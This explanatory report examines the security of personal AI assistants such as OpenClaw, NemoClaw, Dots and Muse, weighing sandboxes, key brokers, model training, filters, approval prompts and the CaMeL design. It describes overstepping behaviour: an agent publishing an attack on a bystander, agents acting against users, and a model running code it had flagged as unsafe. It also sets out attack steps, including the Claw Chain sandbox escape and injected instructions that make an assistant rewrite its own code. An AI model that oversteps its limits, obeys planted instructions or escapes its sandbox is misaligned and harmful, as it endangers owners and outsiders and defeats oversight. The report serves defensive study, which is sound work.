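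The article also had effects that an apology could not undo. In a follow-up post, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with the assistant. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations that an AI had invented and attributed to him, and later admitted the mistake.

MoltMatch also harmed a bystander. AFP found that one of its popular profiles used photos of a model without her consent. A person may have chosen the photos, so this case is weaker evidence of what assistants do unprompted.

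Online services can prevent some of this harm. If the gym's software had checked who was cancelling, the other customer would have kept their place. No similar check can protect someone's reputation, because anyone can publish an article about a stranger without the stranger's permission. Owners therefore have more reason to make their assistants ask them before taking actions that affect other people, even when the risk to themselves is small.

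### Why the incidents give no rate

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 records of AI failures, attacks and demonstrated weaknesses. In 92 of them a system failed without an attacker, and 87 of those failures caused real harm. The researchers warn that the registry cannot be used to estimate failure rates. Like any list of incidents, it leaves out successful tasks and unreported failures.

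The share of harmful incidents that happen without an attacker depends on what a catalogue includes. In the catalogue by Wang, Alam and colleagues, 62 of 72 harmful incidents (86%) had no attacker, compared with 87 of 184 (47%) in the registry. The registry also covers attacks on AI systems and harm from people acting on an AI's output, which helps explain the gap.

Other collections have the same problem. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from the AI evaluation organization METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for conversations in which AI systems had deceived users or worked against them. They found nearly 700 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, and incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show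 Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds*. The rise could mean that AI systems were behaving worse, that more people were using them, or that more users were posting about failures.

Controlled tests record successes as well as failures, but researchers choose situations in which mistakes are likely, and these are far less common in ordinary work. *SNARE* (2026), for example, reports that programming assistants overstepped on 19.51% of harmless tasks in scenarios built to provoke overstepping.

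Even a low rate of harmful mistakes could matter for an assistant that works all day. An assistant that does 20 tasks a day would make about seven harmful mistakes a year if it made one in every 1,000 tasks, and about one every 14 years if it made one in every 100,000. To find out which rate is closer to the truth, researchers would need to follow a representative group of owners and record every task, including the uneventful ones.

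## How far does isolation limit the damage?

Isolation restricts what an assistant can reach, whatever causes it to misbehave. If a sandbox blocks access to the family photos, neither a malicious skill nor a misread request can cause the assistant to delete them. The protection depends on whether the sandbox is switched on and what the owner lets the assistant reach.

### OpenClaw's default settings

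OpenClaw 2.0 still runs commands on the owner's computer without a sandbox or approval prompts by default. TechSpot's *OpenClaw 2.0 lands with an easier setup and a rebuilt browser app* (2026) notes that sandboxing is still off by default, but also lists several security improvements in the release, including a way to enter passwords without the model seeing them.

ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw’s Security Boundaries* (2026) describes a test of a later version, 2026.9.3. The assistant could run shell commands and read, change and delete files outside its workspace, the folder meant for its work. This account is an AI-written summary of one person's blog post, so it is weak evidence, but it matches OpenClaw's own description of the defaults. OpenClaw's built-in security audit also flagged as critical that a small model in that installation had web access without a sandbox. A separate OpenClaw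 command shows where the assistant's commands will run.

The defaults also affect how safe the owner's keys are. Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* explains that early versions kept every API key in one plain-text file that every skill could read. The assistant's memory was in plain text too. 1Password, which makes a password manager, noted that these files were in predictable places, where password-stealing malware already looks.

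OpenClaw now has a shared store for secrets. Once someone saves a protected secret there, OpenClaw does not display it again. The store is a database file that can be opened only by the user account that owns it. The OpenClaw project says the store is "not an HSM" (hardware security module, a device that uses keys without releasing them) and directs owners who need stronger protection to an outside vault.

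File permissions keep other users of the computer out of the file of secrets, but they don't keep out an unsandboxed assistant, which normally runs under the same login as the gateway. Encrypting the file would help if a thief stole a backup. It would help less against an assistant that an attacker has tricked, because the gateway has to unlock the secrets while the owner is away, and a program under the same login can usually get at whatever the gateway uses to unlock them.

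An owner can replace a key in OpenClaw's settings with a reference to the store, but OpenClaw warns that the assistant can still read any plain-text copy left on the disk. Owners who move their keys must therefore also delete the old copies from several configuration files. OpenClaw includes a command that searches for these copies.

### What each layer blocks

An owner can combine several kinds of isolation, and each leaves something open.

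| Layer | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate computer or user account | Access to the owner's personal files and saved logins | Every account the owner connects to the assistant |
| Container | Access to most of the computer's files and programs | Shared folders, and tools that run outside the container |
| Read-only files | Lasting changes to programs, settings or memory | Reading private data and sending it out |
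| List of permitted network destinations | Uploads to an attacker's own server | Leaks through a permitted site |
| Short-lived credentials with narrow scope | Later use of a stolen key, or use for another purpose | Misuse within the permitted time and scope |
| Broker that holds the keys | Theft of the key, if the broker never reveals it | Harmful requests that use the key |

A separate computer, such as a Mac mini bought for the assistant, holds no family photos until the owner signs in to the family's cloud account on it. But many owners buy the machine so that the assistant can manage their accounts, so they connect them. A separate machine also does little to protect outsiders, as in Shambaugh's case.

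OpenClaw's container mode is stricter than the defaults suggest. While a sandbox is running, the model cannot choose to run a command outside it. A command that specifies a sandbox fails if the owner has not set one up, instead of running directly on the computer. OpenClaw checks the path of each folder the owner shares with the container before and after following any links, so that a link cannot lead to a protected folder. Even so, OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes the result as useful for "when the model does something dumb" but "not a perfect security boundary".

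The standard container has no network connection, which is safe but rules out any command that needs the internet. Owners who want to allow limited access need a list of permitted destinations. OpenClaw can send its web traffic through a filtering proxy, but the owner has to find, install and configure the proxy. Other products do more of this work. Docker's *Default security posture* describes local sandboxes for coding agents that block ordinary outgoing connections unless a rule allows the destination.

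Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. OpenClaw's optional cloud workers feature runs a session's programming work on a temporary cloud machine. That machine receives credentials that expire after ten minutes, and it holds no lasting key for the language model, GitHub or the cloud service. It sends its model requests through the gateway, which accepts only a fixed list of operations from it. An attacker who controls the machine could still misuse the credentials before they expire.

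Limiting what an assistant can access matters as much as limiting how long it has access. Auth0 argues that encrypting OpenClaw's keys would not have fixed the problem, since every skill shared them. It recommends delegated access, which gives an assistant or skill its own limited permission to use a service. Auth0 sells products for managing logins, but its point is sound. A calendar skill that only has permission to read the calendar has no payment key to leak.

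### Keys the assistant can use but not read

A broker can either hand a key to the assistant or use the key on its behalf, and the second is much safer.

According to OpenClaw's *1Password secrets broker*, an optional plugin for 1Password lets the owner register up to 32 items and decide whether the assistant gets each one automatically, after approval or never. A request for approval fails if nobody answers within ten minutes. If the owner clicks "allow always", the permission lasts 30 days by default and covers only that agent and that item.

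These rules stop the assistant from browsing the whole vault, but the model can read any password the assistant fetches. OpenClaw then removes the password from its saved record of that step, but the plugin does not remove copies the model makes in later messages or tool calls. An attacker could try to make the model repeat the password by placing a malicious instruction in the same conversation.

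1Password describes a different arrangement for Anthropic's Claude, in which Claude asks for access to a website, the owner approves, and 1Password fills in the login without showing the model the password. OpenClaw can do something similar for requests between programs. The assistant receives a placeholder instead of a key, and a proxy swaps in the real key only when the request goes to the service the key belongs to. An attacker who persuaded the assistant to send the placeholder elsewhere would get a useless string. This proxy is off by default, and OpenClaw says it does not replace isolating the assistant's programs and network.

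Hiding a key doesn't prevent its misuse. Suppose a shop owner's assistant has a placeholder for her Stripe key, and a false memory causes it to refund a batch of customers, as in the experiments by Wang, Tu and colleagues. The refund request goes to Stripe, so the proxy inserts the real key as usual. The shop loses the money even though the attacker never sees the key.

### OpenClaw, NemoClaw and NanoClaw

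The three projects isolate different parts of the assistant. OpenClaw's own sandbox contains only the tools, such as the shell and the functions that read and write files. The gateway, chat connections and credentials stay outside it.

NemoClaw, which NVIDIA released in March 2026, puts an entire OpenClaw installation inside a sandbox. A separate program, OpenShell, enforces the sandbox's limits. NVIDIA's *What Is the Simplest Way to Add Privacy and Security Controls* explains that these limits take effect before the assistant starts and require no changes to its code. The assistant can write to only two folders, and all other system folders are read-only. OpenShell also intercepts every request to the language model and sends it to the provider the owner chose. If the assistant tries to contact a site not on the permitted list, OpenShell blocks the connection and asks the owner about it.

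This is a much better starting point than an open shell on the owner's laptop, but the list is fairly permissive. According to NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?*, the default destinations in April included GitHub, Telegram, ClawHub and npm, a public catalogue of JavaScript packages. Each has an obvious use, but people can also publish files on GitHub and send them over Telegram, so an attacker might not need his own server. A list of sites cannot prevent this unless it also limits what the assistant may do on each one.

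NanoClaw uses containers, which makes it closer to NemoClaw than to OpenClaw's defaults. But an assistant's safety also depends on which folders its owner shares, which credentials they supply and which sites they let it contact.

### How isolation fails in practice

In May 2026, the data-security company Cyera published four flaws that let an attacker escape one of OpenClaw's sandboxes. Owners can use OpenShell through NemoClaw or for OpenClaw's own sandbox, and two of the flaws concerned the second setup. Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026) explains how the four flaws work together.

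1. The attacker gets code running inside the sandbox, for example through a malicious plugin or a prompt injection.
2. The code asks to read a permitted file. OpenClaw checks the file's location, but before opening it, the code swaps in a link to a file outside the sandbox. Another flaw lets a command that looks harmless when OpenClaw checks it reveal API keys when the shell runs it.
3. The code labels its own requests as coming from the owner. OpenClaw accepted that label without comparing it with the login, so the attacker could control the gateway's settings and scheduled jobs.
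4. The attacker uses the file-swapping trick again, this time to write outside the sandbox and plant a program that gives lasting access.

Cyera rated the writing flaw 9.6 out of 10 for severity. The Next Web's *Four OpenClaw flaws let attackers steal data, escalate privileges, and plant backdoors* reports that version 2026.4.22 fixed all four flaws. Cyera cited two internet scans that found about 65,000 and 180,000 publicly reachable OpenClaw servers. These figures are a poor measure of how many owners were at risk from the full chain, because the attack starts inside the sandbox rather than with a connection from the internet.

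Claw Chain is a good reason to install updates, but the sandbox is still worth using because malicious code on an unsandboxed installation can read the owner's files without exploiting any flaw.

The settings that control isolation need protection too. OpenClaw gives the model a tool for changing some of the gateway's settings, with a guard meant to block changes to dangerous ones. The guard relied on a list of forbidden settings that the developers updated by hand, and they didn't always add new settings to it. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) explains that a fooled model with access to this tool could change how OpenClaw ran commands, connected to the network or forwarded credentials. The changes could survive a restart.

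Version 2026.4.23 reversed the rule. The guard now lets the model change only a short list of settings, mostly for prompts and models. If the developers forget to classify a new setting, it stays locked, whereas the old guard left it open.

Guarding one tool does not protect the assistant's own program. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), by Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM, describes this risk in OpenClaw's code as it stood in February. An unsandboxed assistant can reach its own program files, so a malicious instruction could lead it to edit its code and disable its security features. If the owner has also let the login it runs under use administrator rights without a password, the assistant could change the passwords of the computer's users.

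Eykholt and colleagues argued this from the code alone, and Pirch and colleagues later demonstrated it. They sent OpenClaw a message telling it to replace part of its own code, and it ran the altered version after a restart. The attack worked when OpenClaw used Qwen3.5, an open model, but failed with GPT-5.5. An owner who relies on the model to refuse has no protection if it complies. Making the program files read-only from outside the assistant would block the attack even then.

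Containers can also provide less protection than expected. In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues tested two commercial products that ran agents in containers. One helped programmers find bugs in code stored on GitHub, and its agent could use only a short list of shell commands. Two of the allowed commands, `sed` and `find`, have lesser-known features that run other commands, so the testers could run any command by writing a malicious bug report. From inside the container, they could also reach cloud storage that held copies of other code the product was working on.

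The other product let customers build their own chatbots. Its container had no limits on outgoing connections, held internal certificates and server addresses, and kept files between sessions, so one customer might have been able to read another's files. When the testers asked the model for code that would give them remote control of the container, it output a warning that the code might be unsafe and ran it anyway. The study does not name the products, and two examples cannot show how common such mistakes are. But both products came from companies with formal security reviews, and a hobbyist setting up a container at home is likely to make some of the same mistakes.

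OpenClaw's own rules are easy to get wrong. Eykholt and colleagues note that a rule can apply to the whole installation, one agent, one session or one tool, and that the order of priority among rules is complicated. An owner may block a tool in one place without realizing that another setting allows it. An automatic audit can miss this because each setting is valid and the audit can't compare the settings with what the owner intended.

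### Borrowing from operating systems

Pirch and colleagues argue that operating systems solved many of these problems decades ago. On a shared computer, a user's program can open a file only through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which blocks access if the program lacks permission. This protects users' files without relying on other users to leave them alone.

In one comparison with an operating system, the model is an untrusted user, the surrounding software is the kernel, tools are the requests that programs make to the kernel, and skills are the programs. The model, rather than the owner, counts as the user because it chooses the actions, and an attacker can manipulate it just as he can manipulate a person. The surrounding software should therefore stay secure even if the model requests a harmful action. In most assistants, however, the model's requests, the memory and the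 file tools share one level of privilege.

The researchers tested 16 attacks on four assistants in spring 2026, using the recommended settings. They ran each attack up to three times and counted it as successful if it worked at least once. The attacker had either persuaded the owner to install a skill or could send the assistant messages. Some attacks did not apply to the assistants with fewer features.

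| Assistant | Design | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features, sandbox off | 16 of 16 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a sandbox | 11 of 16 |
| IronClaw | Rewritten with security as a priority | 7 of 12 |
| Nanobot | Small program, sandbox switched on | 7 of 15 |

The most useful comparison is between OpenClaw and NemoClaw, because both run the same assistant. NemoClaw's sandbox stopped attackers from rewriting the program, changing its configuration, collecting passwords from the computer or making it visit any web address they chose. It did not stop one user from getting another user's secrets, or a skill from overwriting the assistant's memory. Those attacks happen entirely inside the sandbox, where users and skills share the same space. To stop them, the software would have to separate users and skills from each other as well as from the computer.

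OpenClaw's score overstates the risk to someone who uses it alone, because 11 of the 16 attacks came from a person who was allowed to message the assistant, and OpenClaw's trust model treats such people as trusted. With GPT-5.5 in place of Qwen3.5, only 5 of the 16 attacks worked on OpenClaw, although the researchers did not rewrite the failed ones to suit the new model, as a determined attacker would. The researchers wanted to know what the software fails to block when the model follows an attacker's instructions, and the 16 successes measure that rather than how often a stranger would succeed.

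In the main tests, all four assistants also sent an unrequested message to an outsider when the attacker told them to. None of their sandboxes prevented it, because sending messages is part of an assistant's job.

### A perfect sandbox around a mailbox

Suppose Elena wants her assistant to answer routine email, and she isolates it perfectly. The assistant runs on its own computer, has none of her files, and can connect only to her mail provider and the language model. A broker logs it in without revealing her password to it.

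Elena's assistant receives an email from someone claiming to be her landlord's new agent, who asks for her latest payslip to renew the lease. The assistant finds the payslip in her mailbox, attached to a message from her employer, and sends it. Nothing has escaped from the sandbox. The mail provider is on the permitted list, the broker supplied the login as intended, and the assistant used only the account that Elena gave it. From outside, the reply looks the same as one she would have wanted.

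The network list cannot help, because it contains the mail provider's address and not the recipient's. Elena needs limits inside the mailbox. Pirch and colleagues suggest filters that control which accounts an assistant may contact, as well as which sites. Elena could also give her assistant a credential that lets it read mail and save drafts but not send, if her provider offers one.

If Elena lets the assistant write only to people in her address book, it won't reply to the false agent or send the payslip. But it also won't reply to a plumber who writes for the first time to confirm an appointment, so Elena has to answer him herself.

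## Can training, filters, approvals or a different design stop a fooled model?

Elena's sandbox could not protect her because nothing in it checked whether the landlord's agent was real. The model made that judgment and got it wrong. Developers can train the model to be harder to fool, put filters around it, require Elena's approval before it acts, or design the assistant so that a fooled model has little power.

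### Training the model to resist

Developers train a model to resist prompt injection by giving it tasks in which some of the material contains hostile instructions, and rewarding it for finishing the user's task without obeying them. They need a steady supply of new attacks, or the model may learn to recognize only the old ones. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes one source, a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models. The attacker learned through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. OpenAI's latest models had already scored as high as the commonly used tests could measure, so those tests could no longer reveal their weaknesses.

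Results for Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, depend heavily on the attacker. The extra safeguards in the last column are filters, which Anthropic adds to many of its own products.

| Test | What the attacker could do | Success against the model | Success with extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | Try up to 15 ready-made attacks | 1.0% | Not tested |
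| Web browser | Make 10 attempts per scenario, using attacks developed on an older model | 2.64% | 0% |
| Mouse and screen | Make 200 attempts per scenario, after practising on the same scenarios | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Programming | The same | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Programming, stronger attacker | The same, after longer and more varied practice | 56.87% | 12.80% |

The first row gives the chance that at least one of 15 attacks works, and the other rows give the share of all attempts that worked. In the programming tests, the attacker was an automated system from the security company Gray Swan. It could retry as often as most real attackers would want to. It had practised against earlier Claude models, but Gray Swan did not retrain it for Fable 5.1.

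Anthropic considers these programming tests much harsher than real life, because a real attacker doesn't know the target's setup and risks detection with every attempt. Both points are weaker for OpenClaw because its code is public. An attacker can rehearse on a private copy, then send the finished email to thousands of inboxes. He still won't know what each owner has asked the assistant to do, which makes his job harder than Gray Swan's.

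In the test that produced the 56.87% figure, every successful attack went through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 has a separate filter for requests that might involve hacking or biological weapons, and when the filter flags a request, Opus 4.8 can answer instead. This happened to about 64% of the requests in the test, so the model an owner chooses isn't always the one that processes the hostile text. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. That doesn't prove it would have resisted the others, since the filter may have diverted the attacks that looked most like hacking.

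Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, on 9 November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and Fable 5.1's figures may not hold for it. Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as its predecessor, Opus 5, or better on every injection test reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. Gray Swan's first programming attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in only 2.68% of attempts, but the stronger one succeeded in 90.93%.

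Cross (2026) writes in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that OpenAI reported the model resisted 97.13% of indirect injections, which arrive in emails and web pages. The figure may not hold for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. If each attempt has a 2.87% chance of working, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 24 emails has about an even chance of at least one success. The security company PromptArmor says its own benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only one known to have fooled Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. That would make the model unusually resistant, though not immune.

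Scores on a fixed set of attacks also go out of date. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that 15 attempts from Gray Swan's benchmark had a 2.0% chance of fooling Opus 5. By September, the figure for the same model was 4.8%. Gray Swan had changed how it ran the test, but the 670 attacks it had also added probably explain most of the rise.

Models have still become harder to fool. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, an attacker working through the screen and mouse could fool Claude Opus 4.6 on 17.8% of first attempts and had a 78.6% chance of at least one success by the 200th. In the later test of this kind, attackers fooled Fable 5.1 twice in 2,800 attempts. The tests may have used different scenarios and attackers, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but the improvement is probably real.

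These tests measure how often a model obeys planted instructions. A model that never obeyed one could still believe someone who falsely claims to act for the landlord.

### Filters on what comes in and what goes out

A filter can check text before the model acts on it, or check the action the model proposes. Anthropic does both in Claude Code's "auto mode". Probes flag passages in tool results that look like injected instructions. A classifier model blocks tool calls that look dangerous. Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat the two layers independently.

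Simpler filters put markers around outside text, or pass everything between the assistant and its tools through a firewall. Xu and Chen point out that tool results are hard to filter because the assistant reads them repeatedly during a long task. Attackers can also copy the markers. Wang and colleagues describe attacks that imitate the structure of a conversation, so that part of a web page looks like an earlier message from the user.

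The best-known evidence against filters is *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions published in October 2025. They tested 12 published defences against injections and jailbreaks, including four filters. In earlier tests, most of these defences had attack success rates near zero. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and human contestants, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The earlier tests had mostly used attacks written before the defences existed.

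Those defences are now old, and the developers of current ones have had a year to learn from the result. Anthropic makes the same criticism of fixed tests and now publishes results against attackers that practise. In the strongest of its programming tests, the probes cut the share of successful attempts on Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%. That helps an owner who receives one hostile message a great deal. But an attacker who could try 200 times still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the probes.

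In the browser test, auto mode stopped all 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1. The attacks were good, but they had been developed on an older model and not adapted to auto mode. Heaton (2026) reports in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that auto mode also stopped every attack in a test that Anthropic commissioned, but a researcher's targeted attack later succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of attempts.

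Two filters are also not fully independent if the same trick can get past both. The first can pass the payslip request because it resembles normal business mail, and the second can pass the reply for the same reason. Holding email to new recipients, as Varonis recommends, would catch the reply because that rule doesn't depend on interpreting the text.

OpenClaw owners who use an Anthropic model may not get the safeguards in Anthropic's own products. Unless they add filters themselves, the figures without safeguards may be closer to their situation.

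### Asking the owner

An approval prompt pauses the assistant before an action and asks the owner to allow or refuse it. If the gateway enforces the pause, even a fooled model cannot skip it. But the protection depends on the owner reading each request, and someone who has clicked "allow" on forty harmless ones will probably not read the next one carefully. This problem is known as approval fatigue.

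Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode*, a post from March 2026, reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. A careful user would also approve 93% of them if 93% of the proposed actions were fine, so the figure alone doesn't prove that people click without reading, though it is often taken as proof. The rate that matters is how often people approve a harmful action, and measuring it would require planting harmful requests among real ones.

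How people behave when they can switch the prompts off is better evidence of fatigue. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic found that new Claude Code users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newcomers. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. That can work for a programmer at a screen, but not for an owner whose assistant reads email overnight while they sleep.

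One remedy is to ask the user for approval less often. In 2025, Anthropic found that running commands in a sandbox removed 84% of the permission prompts in its own use of Claude Code, since a command that can't reach anything important doesn't need permission. Auto mode goes further and gives most of the decisions to its classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed tool calls, but not the web pages and files Claude has read or Claude's own explanations. An attacker therefore can't put instructions directly into the classifier's input, and a fooled Claude's explanations can't influence its decision. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude has to look for a safer way, and after repeated blocks the software asks the user.

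According to Anthropic's March post, this reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had done more than its user wanted. In many of those misses, the classifier detected the danger but treated something the user had written as permission. More recently, *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails* (Cross, 2026) reports that monitors blocked 96 to 100% of misaligned actions when Anthropic replayed recorded cases. Recorded actions can't adapt after a refusal, so this is weaker evidence about a live attacker.

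For an assistant that takes 200 harmless actions a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would mean about one needless question a day instead of 200, so the owner might actually read it. But the reviewer would also let some harmful actions through without asking her, perhaps one in six if they resemble the 52 real cases.

Approval questions also work better when they describe the specific action. Elena has more reason to stop if she is asked "Send your March payslip to an address you have never written to?" than if she is asked only "Allow the assistant to send an email?" Ordinary software has to fill in the file name and address, because an attacker who has fooled the model can influence any question the model writes.

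Even a good approval prompt can fail if the owner also believes the story. Elena knows that her lease is up for renewal, so she may find the new agent as convincing as the model did. Asking for her approval helps much more when she knows something the assistant doesn't, for example that her landlord always telephones first.

### Fixing the plan before reading the email

A fourth approach assumes that the model will be fooled. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes the best-known example, CaMeL, which divides the work between two models and an ordinary program. The model that chooses the actions never sees the untrusted text.

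Suppose Elena asks her assistant to send Omar the document he requested at their last meeting, and tells it that his address and the document's name are in her meeting notes. Several people can edit those notes. The first model, called the privileged model, sees her request and the list of tools, but not the notes. It writes a short plan in code, roughly like this:

```
notes    = read_file("meeting notes")
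details  = extract(notes, "Omar's address, document name")
document = find_file(details.document)
send_email(details.address, attachment=document)
```

The rest happens as follows.

1. An interpreter, the program that carries out the plan, opens the notes. It labels their contents with where they came from and who may see them.
2. The second model, called the quarantined model, reads the notes and returns an address and a document name. It has no tools. If somebody has written "delete all of Elena's files" in the notes, the sentence may confuse this model, but it can't add a deletion to the plan.
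3. The interpreter finds the document and labels it too, with the list of people who already have access to it. Labels follow the data, so anything the assistant computes from the notes keeps the label of the notes.
4. Before sending, the interpreter compares the labels with a security policy. One possible policy allows an attachment to go only to people who may already read it, or to an address that Elena typed herself.

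The last step is needed because fixing the plan protects only the order of the actions. An attacker who can edit the notes can still replace Omar's address with his own, and the assistant would then follow the correct plan but send the document to the wrong person. The labels let the interpreter detect that the address came from a shared file and that the address's owner has no right to the document. The interpreter then blocks the email or prompts Elena to decide.

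The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks. It completed 77% of them with what they call provable security, while an ordinary assistant without the defence completed 84%. CaMeL also required the models to process almost three times as much text. "Provable" means that no text in the untrusted material, however clever, can make the interpreter break its policies. An attacker therefore gains nothing by retrying, whereas repeated attempts can eventually succeed against a defence that only lowers the attack success rate.

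The guarantee covers only what the policies cover, and somebody has to write them. A policy that lets the assistant email anyone in the address book won't stop a leak to a dishonest colleague. CaMeL also doesn't prevent false content. If Elena asks for a summary of an email, the quarantined model writes it, and an attacker may be able to make that summary misleading. When a policy can't settle a case, the owner has to decide, so strict policies bring back approval fatigue.

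Later work has applied the idea to assistants that operate a computer through the screen. These are harder to plan for in advance because they normally look at each new page before choosing the next click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, from January 2026, Foerster, Mullins and colleagues had a trusted model write the whole plan beforehand, with branches for what might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. This kept up to 57% of the performance of the best models on a standard test of computer tasks. Hostile text could not add steps to the plan, but the researchers found that a page could still display something that sends the assistant down the wrong permitted branch, an attack called "branch steering".

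ZoneClaw, the reorganized memory that Ma and colleagues tested, takes the same approach by keeping outside claims away from the components that plan and act. Its attack success rate was low in tests, but it doesn't offer a guarantee as CaMeL does.

OpenClaw doesn't yet have a setting that turns on CaMeL's protection. The developers would have to label data in every tool and skill. Skills also contain instructions written by strangers, which the planning model is supposed to follow. If a malicious skill's instructions influence the plan, finalizing the plan early preserves the attacker's changes.

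### Meta's Rule of Two

Few developers can rebuild their software in this way, so Meta proposed a simpler rule in *Agents Rule of Two* in October 2025. It lists three properties an assistant can have:

- it processes untrusted input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An assistant should have at most two of them in any one session. If a job needs all three, the assistant should not do it without supervision, such as a person's approval or another reliable check.

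The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta but also covers harmful changes that leak no data. Elena's assistant has all three properties. She could remove one by letting it read mail only from verified contacts, or by having it save drafts for her to send.

Willison welcomed the rule but objected to Meta describing every pair as safe, since an assistant that reads untrusted text and can change things may do damage without access to private data. The agent MJ Rathbun needed only those two properties to publish its attack on Scott Shambaugh, though nobody is known to have injected instructions into it. Limiting an assistant to two properties is safer than allowing all three, but how much harm it can do still depends on its tools.

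Persistent memory also makes Meta's rule harder to apply. The rule applies to a session, and a new session with a fresh context can have a different pair of properties. An assistant might read untrusted web pages in the morning without access to private data, then handle the owner's accounts in the afternoon without reading anything from outside. If it saved a sentence from one of those pages to its memory, the afternoon session also has untrusted input. An owner who relies on separate sessions therefore has to separate the sessions' memory files too.

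### When the next step depends on the email

CaMeL suits a request like the one about Omar because the steps are clear before anyone opens the notes. For many other requests to a personal assistant, the steps depend on what the assistant reads. Suppose Elena writes, "Go through my inbox and deal with anything urgent." The assistant might need to pay a bill, move a dentist's appointment or send the school a signed form, and it can't know which until it reads the emails. AgentDojo includes a similar request, to carry out the tasks listed in an email.

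A planner that hasn't read the inbox can write "read the new messages", but it can't yet choose the steps that depend on what those messages contain. It could prepare a branch for each likely kind of email, such as adding appointments to the calendar and saving replies as drafts. An attacker could then select a branch by sending that kind of email, so each branch has to be harmless even when a stranger triggers it. Saving a draft is harmless, but paying an invoice isn't unless the software also checks that the payee and amount match something Elena agreed to earlier.

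Letting the planner read the emails would solve the usefulness problem, but it would also let a stranger's text influence the choice of actions, which CaMeL is designed to prevent. The quarantined model could instead read each message and propose one step for Elena to approve before the assistant takes it. That works for three urgent emails, but with sixty she would again spend all morning clicking "allow".

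Labels don't remove the difficulty either, because a request from the school and a request from someone pretending to be the school are both labeled as coming from outside. Software can check the sender's address against Elena's contacts, but a real contact's account may be hijacked, or the contact may ask for something Elena would refuse. Elena often hasn't yet decided whether she wants to do what an email asks, so the interpreter has nothing to compare the request with.

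## Do assistants run by large companies remove the risk or move it?

An owner who doesn't want to configure a sandbox, a key broker and sending rules can use an assistant that a company runs on its own computers, with many of these protections already in place. Meta launched its version, Muse, three weeks before OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September 2026. Mark Zuckerberg said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse. OpenAI opened Dots on 2 December to people who pay $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus.

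When a company hosts an assistant, the assistant no longer runs on the owner's computer. The owner still has to give it access to their email, calendar and perhaps a way to spend money, and the company now holds that access too.

### Where Dots and Muse run

Each dot has its own cloud computer and uses the model GPT-6 Astra, according to the launch entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). It works through the apps its owner connects. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* adds that a dot starts with context from ChatGPT's memory, so it may have details of its owner's illness or divorce before the owner connects any apps.

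Notebookcheck explains that ChatGPT's cloud browser is separate from the browser on the owner's device and cannot see that browser's open tabs, history or saved passwords. By default, it asks before opening each new site. Since 2 December, a ChatGPT dot has also been able to sign in to websites with logins the owner has saved, if the owner approves, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). OpenAI says the model doesn't see passwords that come from 1Password.

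That approval covers only the login. The dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the owner clears the cookies, so an owner who lets it into an online shop to check one delivery may leave it signed in for weeks. Owners can limit what it does there. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Custom Rules, where owners set preferences, and a separate check before a dot acts.

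Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes two isolated areas on that machine. The model's commands run in one area, and even a command with administrator rights there doesn't have them outside it. The services that handle security run in the other. A separate program called the Sentinel controls every interaction with the outside world, and Muse can't override it. Meta designed the system assuming that the assistant may be under attack. Pirch and colleagues similarly advise treating the model as an untrusted user.

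| | OpenClaw with default settings | Dots | Muse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where commands run | The owner's computer | A cloud computer for each dot | A virtual machine for each user |
| What it can reach | Whatever the owner's login can reach, plus connected accounts | Connected apps, websites, ChatGPT memory | Connected apps, websites, its own memory |
| Passwords | Readable if the shell can find them | Hidden from the model with 1Password | Hidden from the model |
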